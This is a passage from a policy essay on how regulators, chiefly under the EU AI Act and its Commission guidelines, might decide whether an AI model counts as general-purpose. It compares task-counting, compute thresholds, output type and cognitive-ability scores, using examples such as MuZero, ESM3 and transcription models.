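AI Now also argues that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. This is a serious concern for a definition that depends on what people want from a product. For example, a company might sell insurers software that transcribes a customer's phone call, translates it, estimates the cost of repairs from photographs and drafts a reply. The company could claim that the software has only one valuable task, because only the reply is a product and the rest is internal processing.

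The label is false if the insurer's staff can read the repair estimate and use it to set aside money. If they never see it, the label is true for now, but the day after the regulator's visit the company could add a button that displays it. Counting every skill that a company could easily reveal would prevent this, but it would also mean counting the maze solver's wall detector again, since that needs only a small readout. Requiring companies to notify the regulator before they offer a new output would be less drastic, and fairly easy to check against price lists, manuals and usage records.

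EU practice on high-risk systems offers a partial model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system's intended purpose still depends on how the provider describes it. But under draft guidance from May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A regulator could likewise presume that any result users can obtain is a finished product unless the provider shows otherwise. This rule should also close a gap in the guidance, which may let a provider exclude a use on paper without preventing it.

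Companies might also exaggerate how many tasks their systems can do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general-purpose ones, as if a family doctor had more freedom to operate on eyes than an eye surgeon. Where that is true, a developer gains by advertising extra tasks. Regulators would then have to check that people want the system to do those tasks and that it does them well enough to be worth having.

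### Skills that gain or lose value

Honest classifications also go out of date, because a sub-skill becomes valuable once someone builds a product on it. For example, ESM3 can turn a protein into a list of numbers that represents its biological properties, which other software can use to rank candidates or monitor results. In a program that shows its users only a finished protein design, this list is an intermediate step, but it becomes a product once the provider offers it separately and a laboratory wants it.

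If the provider makes the change, it can reasonably bear the consequences. The case is harder when a stranger extracts an internal signal from an open model and sells it, because the original developer has done nothing new and may not know about it. It would be fairer to classify the stranger's product separately and leave the original model's status unchanged, unless the developer starts to support the new use. That way, the developer's duties would not change every time somebody found a use for part of its network.

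Legislators often tie reassessment to changes in design. According to Mayer Brown, systems already in service when the high-risk rules take effect will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. That approach would miss changes in demand, because a skill can become valuable while the code stays the same. A periodic review, say every two years, would catch most of these changes.

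An older model's outputs can also lose their value. When better translation becomes free, people may stop wanting the model's translations, and the same may happen to its summaries and code. On a strict reading of the test, the model would then no longer be general-purpose, although it could do everything it did before. Attackers might still prefer it if it had weaker safeguards than its successors. A law could keep such a model in the category for as long as people can obtain it.

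## Why one valuable task is not enough

Suppose a company sells a maze solver to warehouses to plan routes for robots between the shelves. Customers pay for the routes, so route planning is a valuable task. The program is still narrow, because it does nothing else that anyone wants. Campos and Laurent's definition of general-purpose AI excludes it by requiring a range of distinct valuable tasks.

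"Range" and "valuable" have to apply to the same tasks. If a law required a range of tasks with at least one valuable task among them, the warehouse program would qualify under a loose reading of "task". Detecting walls and keeping an internal map would count as tasks alongside planning routes, and only the routes would need to be valuable. The second column of the table uses that loose reading.

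| System | Range of distinct tasks, valuable or not | At least one valuable task | Range of distinct valuable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-price formula | No | Yes | No |
| Blind navigation agent in a laboratory | Yes | No | No |
| Maze solver that routes warehouse robots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two valuable tasks are presumably too few as well. A chess engine that chooses moves and judges positions performs two, and so does the Future of Life Institute's image recogniser, which finds skin cancer and potholes. Hardly anyone would put either in the same category as GPT-3. But a court can't determine from the word "range" how many tasks, between two and several hundred, are enough.

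Uuk and colleagues examine four approaches a regulator could take: counting the tasks a system can do (quantity), measuring how well it does them (performance), seeing how easily it takes on new ones (adaptability), and looking for abilities that appear as the system grows (emergence). They want any test to be practical, to work for every kind of AI, and to stay usable as the technology changes.

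### Ten tasks from an official list

Moës's stopgap, ten or so tasks from an official EU list, is the simplest version of the quantity approach. Uuk and colleagues suggest some existing lists that could stand in for the missing official one:

- O*NET's 19,500 or so task statements
- O*NET's 300 "intermediate work activities", which group the work more broadly
- BIG-bench's 213 tasks for language models
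- the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford that sorts AI tasks under headings such as language, speech and computer vision

How hard it is to pass a ten-task test depends on which list defines the tasks. If O*NET's task statements were spread evenly over its work activities, each activity would cover 65 of them. A program that did everything in one activity would then score 65 on the list of task statements and one on the list of work activities. It would pass Moës's test easily or fail it badly, depending on which list the EU had adopted.

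BIG-bench would miss most systems that don't work with text, such as robot controllers. One of its tasks is also to work out whether a random logical expression is true, which a few lines of ordinary code can do perfectly. The AI Index covers more kinds of AI, but its headings include hardware and the environment, which are not tasks.

The 300 work activities are probably the best starting point, because they cover many kinds of work and are broad enough to avoid most duplicates. Someone would still have to delete the entries that are only steps towards other results, and add new tasks as products create them. Uuk and colleagues suggest that EU benchmarking authorities and experts on the AI Board could do this. Until they added the new tasks, the list would undercount what the newest systems can do, and regulators most want to catch those systems.

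A simple count also ignores how different the tasks are. Ten kinds of office writing would count for as much as ten tasks spread over speech, vision, planning and chemistry. A legislature could require ten tasks from at least four fields. That would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "range", but it would exclude systems with many uses in a single field.

### How well a system must do each task

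Counting the tasks a system can do also requires a minimum standard for how well it does them. Without one, Uuk and colleagues' autocomplete program would have an enormous range, because it can write reports, contracts and sonnets, even though it writes them all badly.

A system's range is the number of tasks on which it scores at least the pass mark. A hypothetical model that scores 90 on three tasks, 70 on another five and 45 on another twelve has a range of 20 if the pass mark is 40, eight if it is 60, and three if it is 80. If a general-purpose model must pass at least ten tasks, this one qualifies only at the lowest of these marks. A legislature therefore can't sensibly fix the number of tasks and leave the pass mark for later. The European Union's final Act refers to both in the phrase "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", but that phrase gives no figure for either.

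Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, could supply the scores. Uuk and colleagues warn that many benchmarks go unused and that some are misleading measures of what they are meant to test. They also cite HELM, a project for evaluating language models, which scores each model on several measures because people need more than accuracy.

If the mark follows the best system on the market, an older model drops out of the category when its rivals improve. A fixed mark avoids this. The finished-product condition suggests a rough fixed mark, which is whether people would accept the result and use it. Almost nobody would accept the autocomplete program's report, so report writing would not count as one of its tasks.

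### New tasks and emergent abilities

The adaptability approach considers how a system handles a task that is new to it. A face recogniser produces nothing useful without a picture of a face, but a language model can often sort customer complaints by urgency when given only three examples (few-shot learning) or none (zero-shot learning). Uuk and colleagues note that systems for images, video and virtual environments can do this too.

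Unlike a list, this approach would let a regulator test a system on a task the developer could not have trained it for specifically. The regulator could invent the task after training had finished, keep it secret until the day of the test, and supply a handful of examples. Nobody would need a complete catalogue of tasks in advance. The approach also fits Campos and Laurent's wording, as long as showing a system examples in a prompt doesn't count as adapting it.

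Uuk and colleagues would count a system that passes such a test as general-purpose, but they would not rule out one that fails. They point out that some systems without a fixed purpose cannot pick up new tasks this way.

Emergence is the weakest of the four approaches as a legal test. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to do a task that a model of the same design with 100 billion parameters does well. Researchers had found more than 100 such abilities in language models by late 2022, including modified arithmetic and judgements about causes. But regulators often cannot predict these abilities, and a system with none of them may still be very general. Emergence also doesn't establish range, because a larger model might gain one new ability and have few others. It is more useful as a reason to count the valuable tasks a model can do again whenever a developer releases a larger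 version.

Uuk and colleagues propose that a system should qualify as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, although they also say the approaches work best together. Under this rule, a system needs to pass only the most lenient threshold, so a carelessly drafted test of emergence could include systems that the other three approaches correctly exclude. Counting the tasks on which a system scores above a pass mark is closer to what "range" means. Testing the system on new, secret tasks would be a useful check on that count.

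### Bundles of narrow systems

Suppose a voice assistant takes dictation, translates, identifies songs, reads out recipes and controls the heating, and that its engineers trained a separate model for each job. The assistant does a range of distinct valuable tasks, but the definition by Gutierrez and colleagues still excludes it, because that definition requires the range to include some tasks for which the system was not specifically trained. Campos and Laurent kept this requirement. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post defending the earlier definition, distinguishes two kinds of generality. One is the ability to do tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system, and the other comes from combining many fixed-purpose systems in one product.

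The case for the exclusion is that someone can write down what each part of a bundle is for. The maker can test how well the translator translates and how well the heating controller controls the heating. If one part screened job applicants, the ordinary rules for high-risk purposes would apply to that part. General-purpose AI was given a separate category because no one can list such a system's uses in advance, and a bundle doesn't have that problem.

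Whether engineers trained part of an assistant specially for one task can seem irrelevant to its users. If the assistant mistranslates a label and a patient takes the wrong dose, the harm is the same either way. Triguero and colleagues would count the assistant as general-purpose AI. They call a system "closed-world" if it can do only a fixed set of tasks that its developers trained it for, and treat this as the simplest form of general-purpose AI. They also think that specialised models working together can make up a larger general-purpose system.

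Bundles also create risks that tests of the separate parts can miss. Ten parts can form 90 ordered pairs in which one part's output becomes another's input. If every spoken request goes through the same speech recogniser, a weakness with one regional accent will affect dictation, translation and heating control. People usually associate faults that spread like this with general-purpose models.

The exclusion is harder to apply when an assistant chains its models together. If the assistant connects its speech recogniser to its translator and then to a synthetic voice, it can interpret a live conversation, even though none of the three models was trained to interpret. Read literally, the untrained-task clause would no longer exclude this assistant, unless designing the chain counts as training.

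On balance the exclusion is right, provided that other rules protect users from each part. A long list of uses is more work for a regulator than a short one, but the uses are still known in advance. The maker should have to list the chains it offers and test each one as a separate task. An assistant that passes requests to a large language model is different, because users can ask it for things that aren't on the list.

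### MuZero and other game players

Gutierrez and colleagues call MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, general-purpose. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) applied it to three board games and 57 Atari video games without programming in the rules.

MuZero has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves look promising and how well the game will go. Before each move, MuZero uses these predictions to explore possible continuations, 800 times in board games and 50 times in Atari.

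MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules. By the published scores, MuZero beat the human reference in 51 of the 57 Atari games but scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Outside games, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues used it to choose how strongly to compress each frame of a video (*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, 2022). On 3,062 short clips, it reduced file size by 6.28% on average at the same measured quality.

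However, no single trained network did all this. Schrittwieser and colleagues report using 16 specialised chips for training and 1,000 for self-play in each board game, and 8 for training and 32 for self-play in each Atari game, so the 60 games correspond to 60 separately trained players. Mandhane and colleagues trained another agent, with a redesigned network and a new reward, which cannot play chess and instead chooses a compression setting from 0 to 255.

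*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between reusing a learning algorithm and reusing trained weights. It puts AlphaZero among the systems that need training for each game.

A trained MuZero chess player should count as narrow, and MuZero is better described as a general method for making narrow systems. The definition from Gutierrez and colleagues covers systems that people can adapt, so a defender could argue that it includes MuZero because training it on a new game adapts it. But if training from scratch counts as adaptation, linear regression is also general-purpose, since people can fit it to house prices or crop yields, and the definition was supposed to exclude such methods.

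Newer game-playing models are harder to rule out as general-purpose AI. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The model handles fights in 3D action games, precise jumps in 2D platform games and exploration of computer-generated worlds. It also transfers to games it has not seen, with task success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch, so the untrained-task clause does not exclude it.

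Whether NitroGen has a range depends on whether a regulator counts a thousand separate tasks or a single task, playing video games. Evidence on transfer gives some support to the stricter count. Luo and colleagues describe a study of game-playing models with 120 training configurations, in which a greater variety of game worlds helped in related worlds but did little in distant ones. Skill with the controls carried over more widely than knowledge of particular worlds. Some of what looks like a thousand skills may therefore be the same skill with the controls, used in different games.

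Studios might want a model to test their games, and players might want a teammate, but most people who play games want to do the playing themselves. NitroGen therefore seems to have two or three valuable tasks, which is below any threshold near ten. Gato, an older model from DeepMind that is also on Gutierrez and colleagues' list, has a better claim to being general-purpose because one set of weights covers Atari games, robotics and language.

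### Protein models

The biological models that Bengio and colleagues count as general-purpose, such as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, also perform a range of tasks within one field. The 2025 edition of their report had already allowed systems to qualify if they do a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within a single field such as structural biology.

There is a good case that a system working in one field can perform a range of valuable tasks. Laboratories want a protein's structure, the places where a drug might bind to it, and its interactions with other proteins, each as a finished product. A drug company and a vaccine laboratory can use the same model for quite different projects. The number of fields is also a poor guide to a system's range, because a field can be as wide as medicine or as narrow as reading number plates. Campos and Laurent's wording does not require more than one field.

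Bengio and colleagues count a structure predictor as general-purpose, although it is specialised for a domain, because people can adapt it. Campos and Laurent's wording leaves out adaptation. Without adaptation, AlphaFold 3 takes a description of some molecules and returns their shape, which is close to one task by Crouch and colleagues' test, whichever molecules go in. ESM3 has a stronger claim to being general-purpose because it produces several kinds of output.

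Bengio and colleagues were choosing what to cover in a survey of risks, so including a few borderline models did no harm. A statute has to be stricter, because classifying a model as general-purpose AI brings legal duties. Judged by the number of tasks each can do, AlphaFold 3 probably belongs outside the category and ESM3 near its edge.

### Staying just below the line

A numerical threshold gives developers near it a reason to stay below it. If the threshold is ten tasks, a company with an 18-task model could sell it as two products with nine tasks each. It could also block a few kinds of request, or make the model do badly on the official test.

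Counting only valuable tasks limits some of these tricks, because a company that removes a task its customers want loses sales. A chatbot that refused all but nine kinds of request would lose most of its users, so its maker would be better off accepting the duties. Removing tasks is attractive mainly to companies whose products perform ten or twelve, and it does make those products narrower.

Splitting a model into two products and failing a test on purpose are more serious, because the company gives up nothing. Regulators could deal with splitting by adding up the tasks of all products that run on the same network. For deliberate failure, they could test the version that customers use, without warning. The any-one rule of Uuk and colleagues would also make deliberate failure harder, since a developer would have to fail on all four approaches at once, but it would catch more harmless systems.

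A graded scale removes most of the incentive to drop tasks. Triguero and colleagues define general-purpose systems by degree, using features such as how well a system copes with new tasks and how little data it needs to learn them. On such a scale, a developer who drops a task lowers the system's score slightly and gains nothing. A graded scale works for researchers because they mostly want to compare systems, and a system that can do nine tasks is much like one that can do ten. Scores based on cognitive abilities have the same advantage.

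The same scale can inform a legal decision, but the decision is still yes or no, because a company either has to file technical documentation or it doesn't. If a statute imposes that duty at a score of 60, developers have a reason to aim just below it.

Several small steps would be better than one large one. For example, basic documentation could start at five tasks, testing at ten and an outside audit at thirty. Companies would have less reason to avoid each step, though they would have three boundaries to argue about. Alternatively, ten tasks could be a presumption that either side can rebut. The regulator could then regulate a nine-task product that a company had obviously trimmed to stay under the threshold, but a start-up with eight tasks would never be quite sure that it was exempt.

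## How the EU and other lawmakers draw the line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model by the breadth of what it can do. The Act does not include the official list of tasks that Moës had proposed or set a minimum number of tasks. A year later, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, told companies to start from two things that are easier to check: how much computation went into training the model and what kind of output it produces.

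According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose AI models must prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, while providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

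### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of other products. The definition does not use the word "valuable". Its wording is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

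The first difficulty is that the Act defines "AI system" but does not separately define "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds this pattern across governance frameworks and argues that it causes practical trouble when a law gives model providers and system providers different duties. For example, a chess engine has a network that scores positions and a search that picks the moves. The model performs two tasks if it includes the search, but only one if the search belongs to the system around it.

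The Act's definition mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns to fill in missing parts of its data, such as hidden words in a sentence, so nobody has to label examples. The words "including where" at the start of the phrase make self-supervision an example, not a requirement, so the Act is not tied to one technique, unlike the CEPS definition.

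The Act doesn't define "significant generality" either. The phrase may add nothing to "a wide range of distinct tasks", although the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act) list the two as separate characteristics. If it does add a requirement, a plausible one is the ability to handle tasks the model wasn't trained for. The Act doesn't explicitly require that ability, so a model deliberately trained for twenty unrelated jobs could satisfy the rest of the definition. A lawyer arguing that such a model isn't general-purpose would rely on "significant generality".

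The phrase "capable of" makes the test depend on what the model can do, whereas the Council's 2022 draft depended on what the provider intended. Like Campos and Laurent, the legislature also left out "be adapted to", so a model presumably has to do its tasks without retraining.

"Competently" sets a standard without a numerical threshold, so a court could measure competence against a professional, an ordinary user or the best model on the market.

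"Distinct" excludes duplicate tasks, as it does in the academic definitions, and "wide" presumably makes the requirement stricter than "range" alone. The integration condition excludes very few systems, because a speech recogniser, like many other narrow components, can be built into cars, phones and hospital software.

Finally, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion would be enough to keep the blind navigation agent outside the category while it stayed in the laboratory.

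Article 3(66) separately defines general-purpose AI systems. Such a system must contain a general-purpose model and be able to serve a variety of purposes. A voice assistant built from ten narrow models is therefore not a general-purpose system, however many things it does. Gutierrez and colleagues' untrained-task clause excludes it too. Recital 100 adds that the finished system must itself be able to serve a variety of purposes. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a program that only screens job applicants, the program is not a general-purpose system, even though the model is still a general-purpose model.

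### The one-billion-parameter indication

Under Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) "should be considered" general if developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The recital treats parameter count as one way among others to determine generality. It gives no reason to exclude smaller models, and it doesn't define "a large amount of data".

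Taken literally, the clue would also cover some narrow models. A network with two billion parameters that learned from decades of satellite records by predicting missing measurements would meet every condition in the recital, even if it could only forecast the weather. *Recital 99* points towards a narrower class, giving large generative models as the typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

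### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that Article 3(63) gives providers no specific criteria for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks that such a model must be able to perform, because general-purpose models have so many capabilities and uses.

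The Commission instead set an "indicative criterion" for general-purpose AI. A model meets it if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (including computer code and speech), or images or video from text. ESM3 fails the criterion because it generates none of these outputs.

The Commission prefers computation to a parameter count because computation reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, while a model with seven billion reaches it after about 2.4 trillion.

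The Commission says that 10²³ operations is typical for training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, but two of the language models in its annex reach only one of these numbers. One has 3.8 billion parameters, enough to satisfy the recital, but used 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the criterion. The other has only 600 million parameters, but it meets the criterion because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

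The threshold also rose tenfold within three months, to 10²³ operations. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reported that the spring 2025 consultation draft had set it at 10²². The European Commission explains that several of its earlier reference models had used less than 10²³ operations, but that academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That is a reasonable argument about who should have to do the paperwork, but it doesn't concern how many tasks those models could perform.

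The measurement of compute is also imprecise. The Commission allows an error of 30% in a provider's estimate. For one image model in the annex, it multiplied 200,000 hours of chip time by assumed values for peak speed and utilisation. With utilisation at 50%, this gives about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. At 40%, the same model would have used about 8.6 × 10²² and fallen below the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. A model that meets the criterion still falls outside the category if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that misses the criterion can still qualify if it is unusually broad. Hard cases therefore depend on the wording of the statute, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret authoritatively. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general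 purpose AI models* (2025), written by lawyers for Technology's Legal Edge, says the wording is probably vague on purpose, to leave room for new technology, but notes that companies still have to assess their own models closely.

### Heavily trained models that stay outside

The guidelines are most informative where they apply the exception. The European Commission describes a series of models that each used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, and excludes every one that can do only a narrow set of tasks. The excluded jobs are:

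- transcribing speech, or generating speech from text
- sharpening images, or filling in their damaged parts
- playing chess or video games
- modelling weather patterns or physical systems
- generating music from text prompts and lyrics, or generating sound effects

A transcription model with that much training has surely picked up many sub-skills. It probably has to distinguish speech from background noise, identify the language, and use the rest of the sentence to choose between "their" and "there". The Commission counts none of these and describes the model's tasks as "transcribing speech", which is the result a customer wants. Campos and Laurent's definition would treat the model the same way, but it also has a term for why the sub-skills don't count.

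The music example is harder to explain. The Commission considers text-to-image models suited to a wide range of distinct tasks because they can produce such varied pictures. A music model can also produce varied output, from lullabies to film scores, yet the Commission regards generating music as a narrow set of tasks. Under the test of Crouch and colleagues, each model might be doing just one task, since the form of its input and output never changes. The best defence of the distinction is that people use pictures for more unrelated purposes, such as advertisements, diagrams and kitchen designs. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about what people want the results for, which the criterion does not measure.

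The Commission also applies its criterion unevenly. It says that the image-sharpening model meets it because the model can generate images, although the criterion requires generating images from text. The model is too narrow to count as general-purpose anyway, but the mistake suggests that officials had a good idea of which models they wanted to exclude before they applied the criterion.

### Which phrases replace "valuable"

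The "wide range" requirement is enough to exclude very small systems. A maze solver with three or four sub-skills doesn't perform a wide range of tasks, even if each sub-skill counts as a task.

The absence of the word "valuable" matters more for a large narrow system that displays its intermediate results. Suppose a network that drives cars also shows engineers accurate readings of lane positions, the wording of road signs, the distance to each pedestrian, the state of the traffic lights and a dozen other things. It arguably performs each of these tasks competently. The tasks are also distinct, and a mapping company could build some of the readings into its own products. Under a literal interpretation of Article 3(63), the network might therefore perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If only valuable tasks counted, driving would be its only task until somebody wanted the other readings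 for their own sake.

Under the guidelines, the driving network does not count as general-purpose AI because it generates neither language nor images from text. Output type is thus a rough substitute for value. A language model's text is usually a finished product that people read, whereas lane positions and wall maps are usually steps towards something else.

The substitute can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model might write text that only another program reads, and a model such as ESM3 can produce finished products that are not language.

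The Commission's examples also rely partly on the phrase "trained specifically for", which describes every model that falls outside the definition despite being trained with a lot of compute. Article 3(63), however, does not refer to a developer's aims. The Commission probably uses the phrase only to describe typical narrow models. If officials began to treat it as a condition, they would bring back something close to the untrained-task clause.

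### Four systems under the EU rules

The table applies the rules to four systems. The first is the maze solver that plans routes for warehouse robots. If it has ten million parameters and learned from two billion steps, as many as the blind agents took, the same estimate gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about a millionth of the threshold. The chess engine and the transcription model are the Commission's examples, and the language model is the 3.8-billion-parameter model in its annex.

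| System | Operations in training | Counts as generating language, or images or video from text? | Wide range of distinct tasks? | Likely result in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze solver for warehouses | About 10¹⁷ | No | No | Outside |
| Chess engine | 10²⁴ | No | No | Outside |
| Transcription model | 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Outside, by exception |
| Small language model | 7.5 × 10²² | Yes | Probably | Probably inside, by exception |

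Campos and Laurent's definition would most likely give the same four results, though for different reasons. The chess engine, for example, would still not count as general-purpose because it can perform too few valuable tasks, however much computation went into it.

The transcription model could change category without any more training if it turned out to have wider abilities than advertised. Suppose it can also translate what it hears, label the speakers, summarise a meeting and answer questions about the recording. Each of these tasks is useful on its own. At some point the set of tasks would no longer be narrow, and the exception that kept the model out of the general-purpose category would no longer apply. The guidelines do not specify how many tasks that would take.

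The small language model is the most doubtful case of the four. Its provider could rely only on the number in the guidelines, but that would be risky, because the model has nearly four times the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. If it writes acceptable letters, translations and simple programs, it meets the definition in the Act regardless of the criterion in the guidelines. Conversely, the provider of the 600-million-parameter model could argue that its model does all these things too badly to be competent. In both cases, the argument would have to be about whether people would accept and use the results.

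### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended many parts of the AI Act, left the definition unchanged. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, it altered only one existing definition in Article 3, that of a safety component, and added two for company sizes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also seem unchanged, since in May 2026 their page still offered only the July 2025 version. The Commission has said that it may revise them and might use benchmarks as a criterion in future.

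The consequences of the label did change. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Omnibus also made the Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both. A model's classification can therefore determine whether the Office or a national authority supervises the group's finished product.

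### American definitions

Some American drafts use the EU's wording. Law Insider's *General-purpose artificial intelligence model definition* includes a bill that repeats the phrases about significant generality, competent performance and distinct tasks almost exactly. The bill omits the reference to self-supervision, but this doesn't change the definition because the reference was only an illustration. The meanings of "competently" and "wide" are as uncertain as in the EU's text, and the bill lacks the Commission's guidelines to reduce that uncertainty.

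California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the largest models, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This restores the criterion of adaptability, which Campos and Laurent deleted because BERT had been adapted in so many ways. On its own, the definition could cover BERT, but this doesn't matter in practice because the law's main duties apply only to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a thousand times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. The foundation-model wording would affect who has these duties only if someone spent that much computation on a narrow model, such as a weather forecaster.

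New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, did not require a frontier model to be broad. It defined one as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and added some models made by distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A chess engine that exceeded both thresholds would have qualified. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Wang, Selbst and colleagues, in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, find a mismatch between the New York bill's definition of AI and its provisions on stolen model weights. The bill defined AI as something that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which suits narrow systems, but the provisions were plainly meant for generative ones.

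The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did depend on what the tasks were. The model had to be broadly applicable and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order selected tasks by their danger, whereas Campos and Laurent select them by whether anyone wants the result. Selecting by danger suits rules about weapons, but it would leave translation and bookkeeping out of a count of a model's uses.

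### What compute and output type can stand in for

The case for the Commission's approach is mostly practical. A start-up can quickly multiply two numbers, before it has any customers, and get the same answer as the regulator. Judging a model by what people want from it requires evidence about users, and two honest officials could disagree about whether a confidence score or a map of walls is a finished product. Wang and colleagues grant that computing thresholds are clear and consistent, and let a regulator act before anyone releases a harmful model.

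They nevertheless think lawmakers should use such measures sparingly. They argue that the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI matters because a narrow system has a known job. An evaluator can test it on that job, limit the test to the inputs it will meet, and expect another evaluator to get the same result. Its developer also usually knows how the customer will use it. All of this is much harder with a general-purpose model. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and each use raises different legal problems. These uses have little in common beyond technical facts about the model, such as its size, and rules based on those facts tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

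Computing thresholds can also include harmless systems and exclude harmful ones. Wang and colleagues give the examples of climate models, which may use enormous amounts of computation harmlessly, and misinformation bots, which may need very little. The Commission's second condition excludes climate models because they produce the wrong type of output. A bot that uses little computation would still be left out unless the exception for unusually broad models applied, and a bot with only one job would not qualify for it.

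Companies can also redesign their products around a technical rule. When EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, could play a similar role in AI. For the threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters. This excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so a distilled model can be much more capable than its count suggests.

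Wang and colleagues would accept technical measures only under three conditions: a rule about uses and effects is impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The EU's basic duties probably fail the second condition, because missing documentation or a missing copyright summary is a nuisance rather than a severe risk. The extra duties for models with systemic risk are more likely to meet it.

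Still, the objection is weaker against a presumption than against a fixed rule. The Act's definition still applies, and most providers can use the 10²³ threshold to judge whether their models probably meet it. A provider or the Commission can then show that a particular model is an exception. The basic duties also address one of the problems that Wang and colleagues describe, since they require a model's developer to share some of its information with companies that build on the model. The guidelines don't state a test for the exceptions. Providers and the Commission could use the finished-product test, which is based on the distinct results people want from a model and would accept.

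This would avoid the difficult judgement for most models. Today's leading models exceed the EU threshold many times over, and people want hundreds of different results from them, so they qualify under every definition discussed here. The wording determines whether less clear cases qualify, such as a language model small enough to run on a phone, a protein model with several outputs, or a transcription service that has begun to answer questions about the calls it records.

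## Measuring generality through cognitive abilities

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe one way the European Commission could use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and the study does not express the Commission's position. They score models on a few cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, that make many tasks possible, rather than counting the tasks people want from a model.

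People value these abilities for the tasks they make possible. When a tenant asks which clause of a lease deals with pets, for example, the model needs attention and search to find it. Campos and Laurent's definition counts only the answer, whereas Burden and colleagues score the abilities used to find it, regardless of whether anyone wants the answer.

Measuring abilities is still useful because some of them apply to many tasks. Reasoning helps with contracts, computer code and tax forms, whereas wall detection helps with little besides mazes. A high reasoning score is therefore some evidence that a model can do many tasks, including ones that no one has listed.

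### From 14 abilities to four

Burden and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in people. It puts general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Other researchers had already turned this into a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI, including memory, vision, hearing, planning, navigation and understanding other minds. Burden and colleagues keep four, partly to reduce the work for developers:

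- Attention and search is the ability to focus on relevant information and find items that meet given criteria.
- Comprehension and compositional expression covers understanding language or other representations of ideas, and producing them.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction means generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning means working with numbers and applying rules to reach conclusions.

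They regard these four as a minimum and accept that a different selection may be reasonable. They leave out physical skills because many of the demanding tasks people associate with general-purpose models don't require them. This omission suits language models better than robots. A household robot that cooks, cleans and folds laundry on request might score poorly, even though its owner values all three tasks.

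### How a model gets its scores

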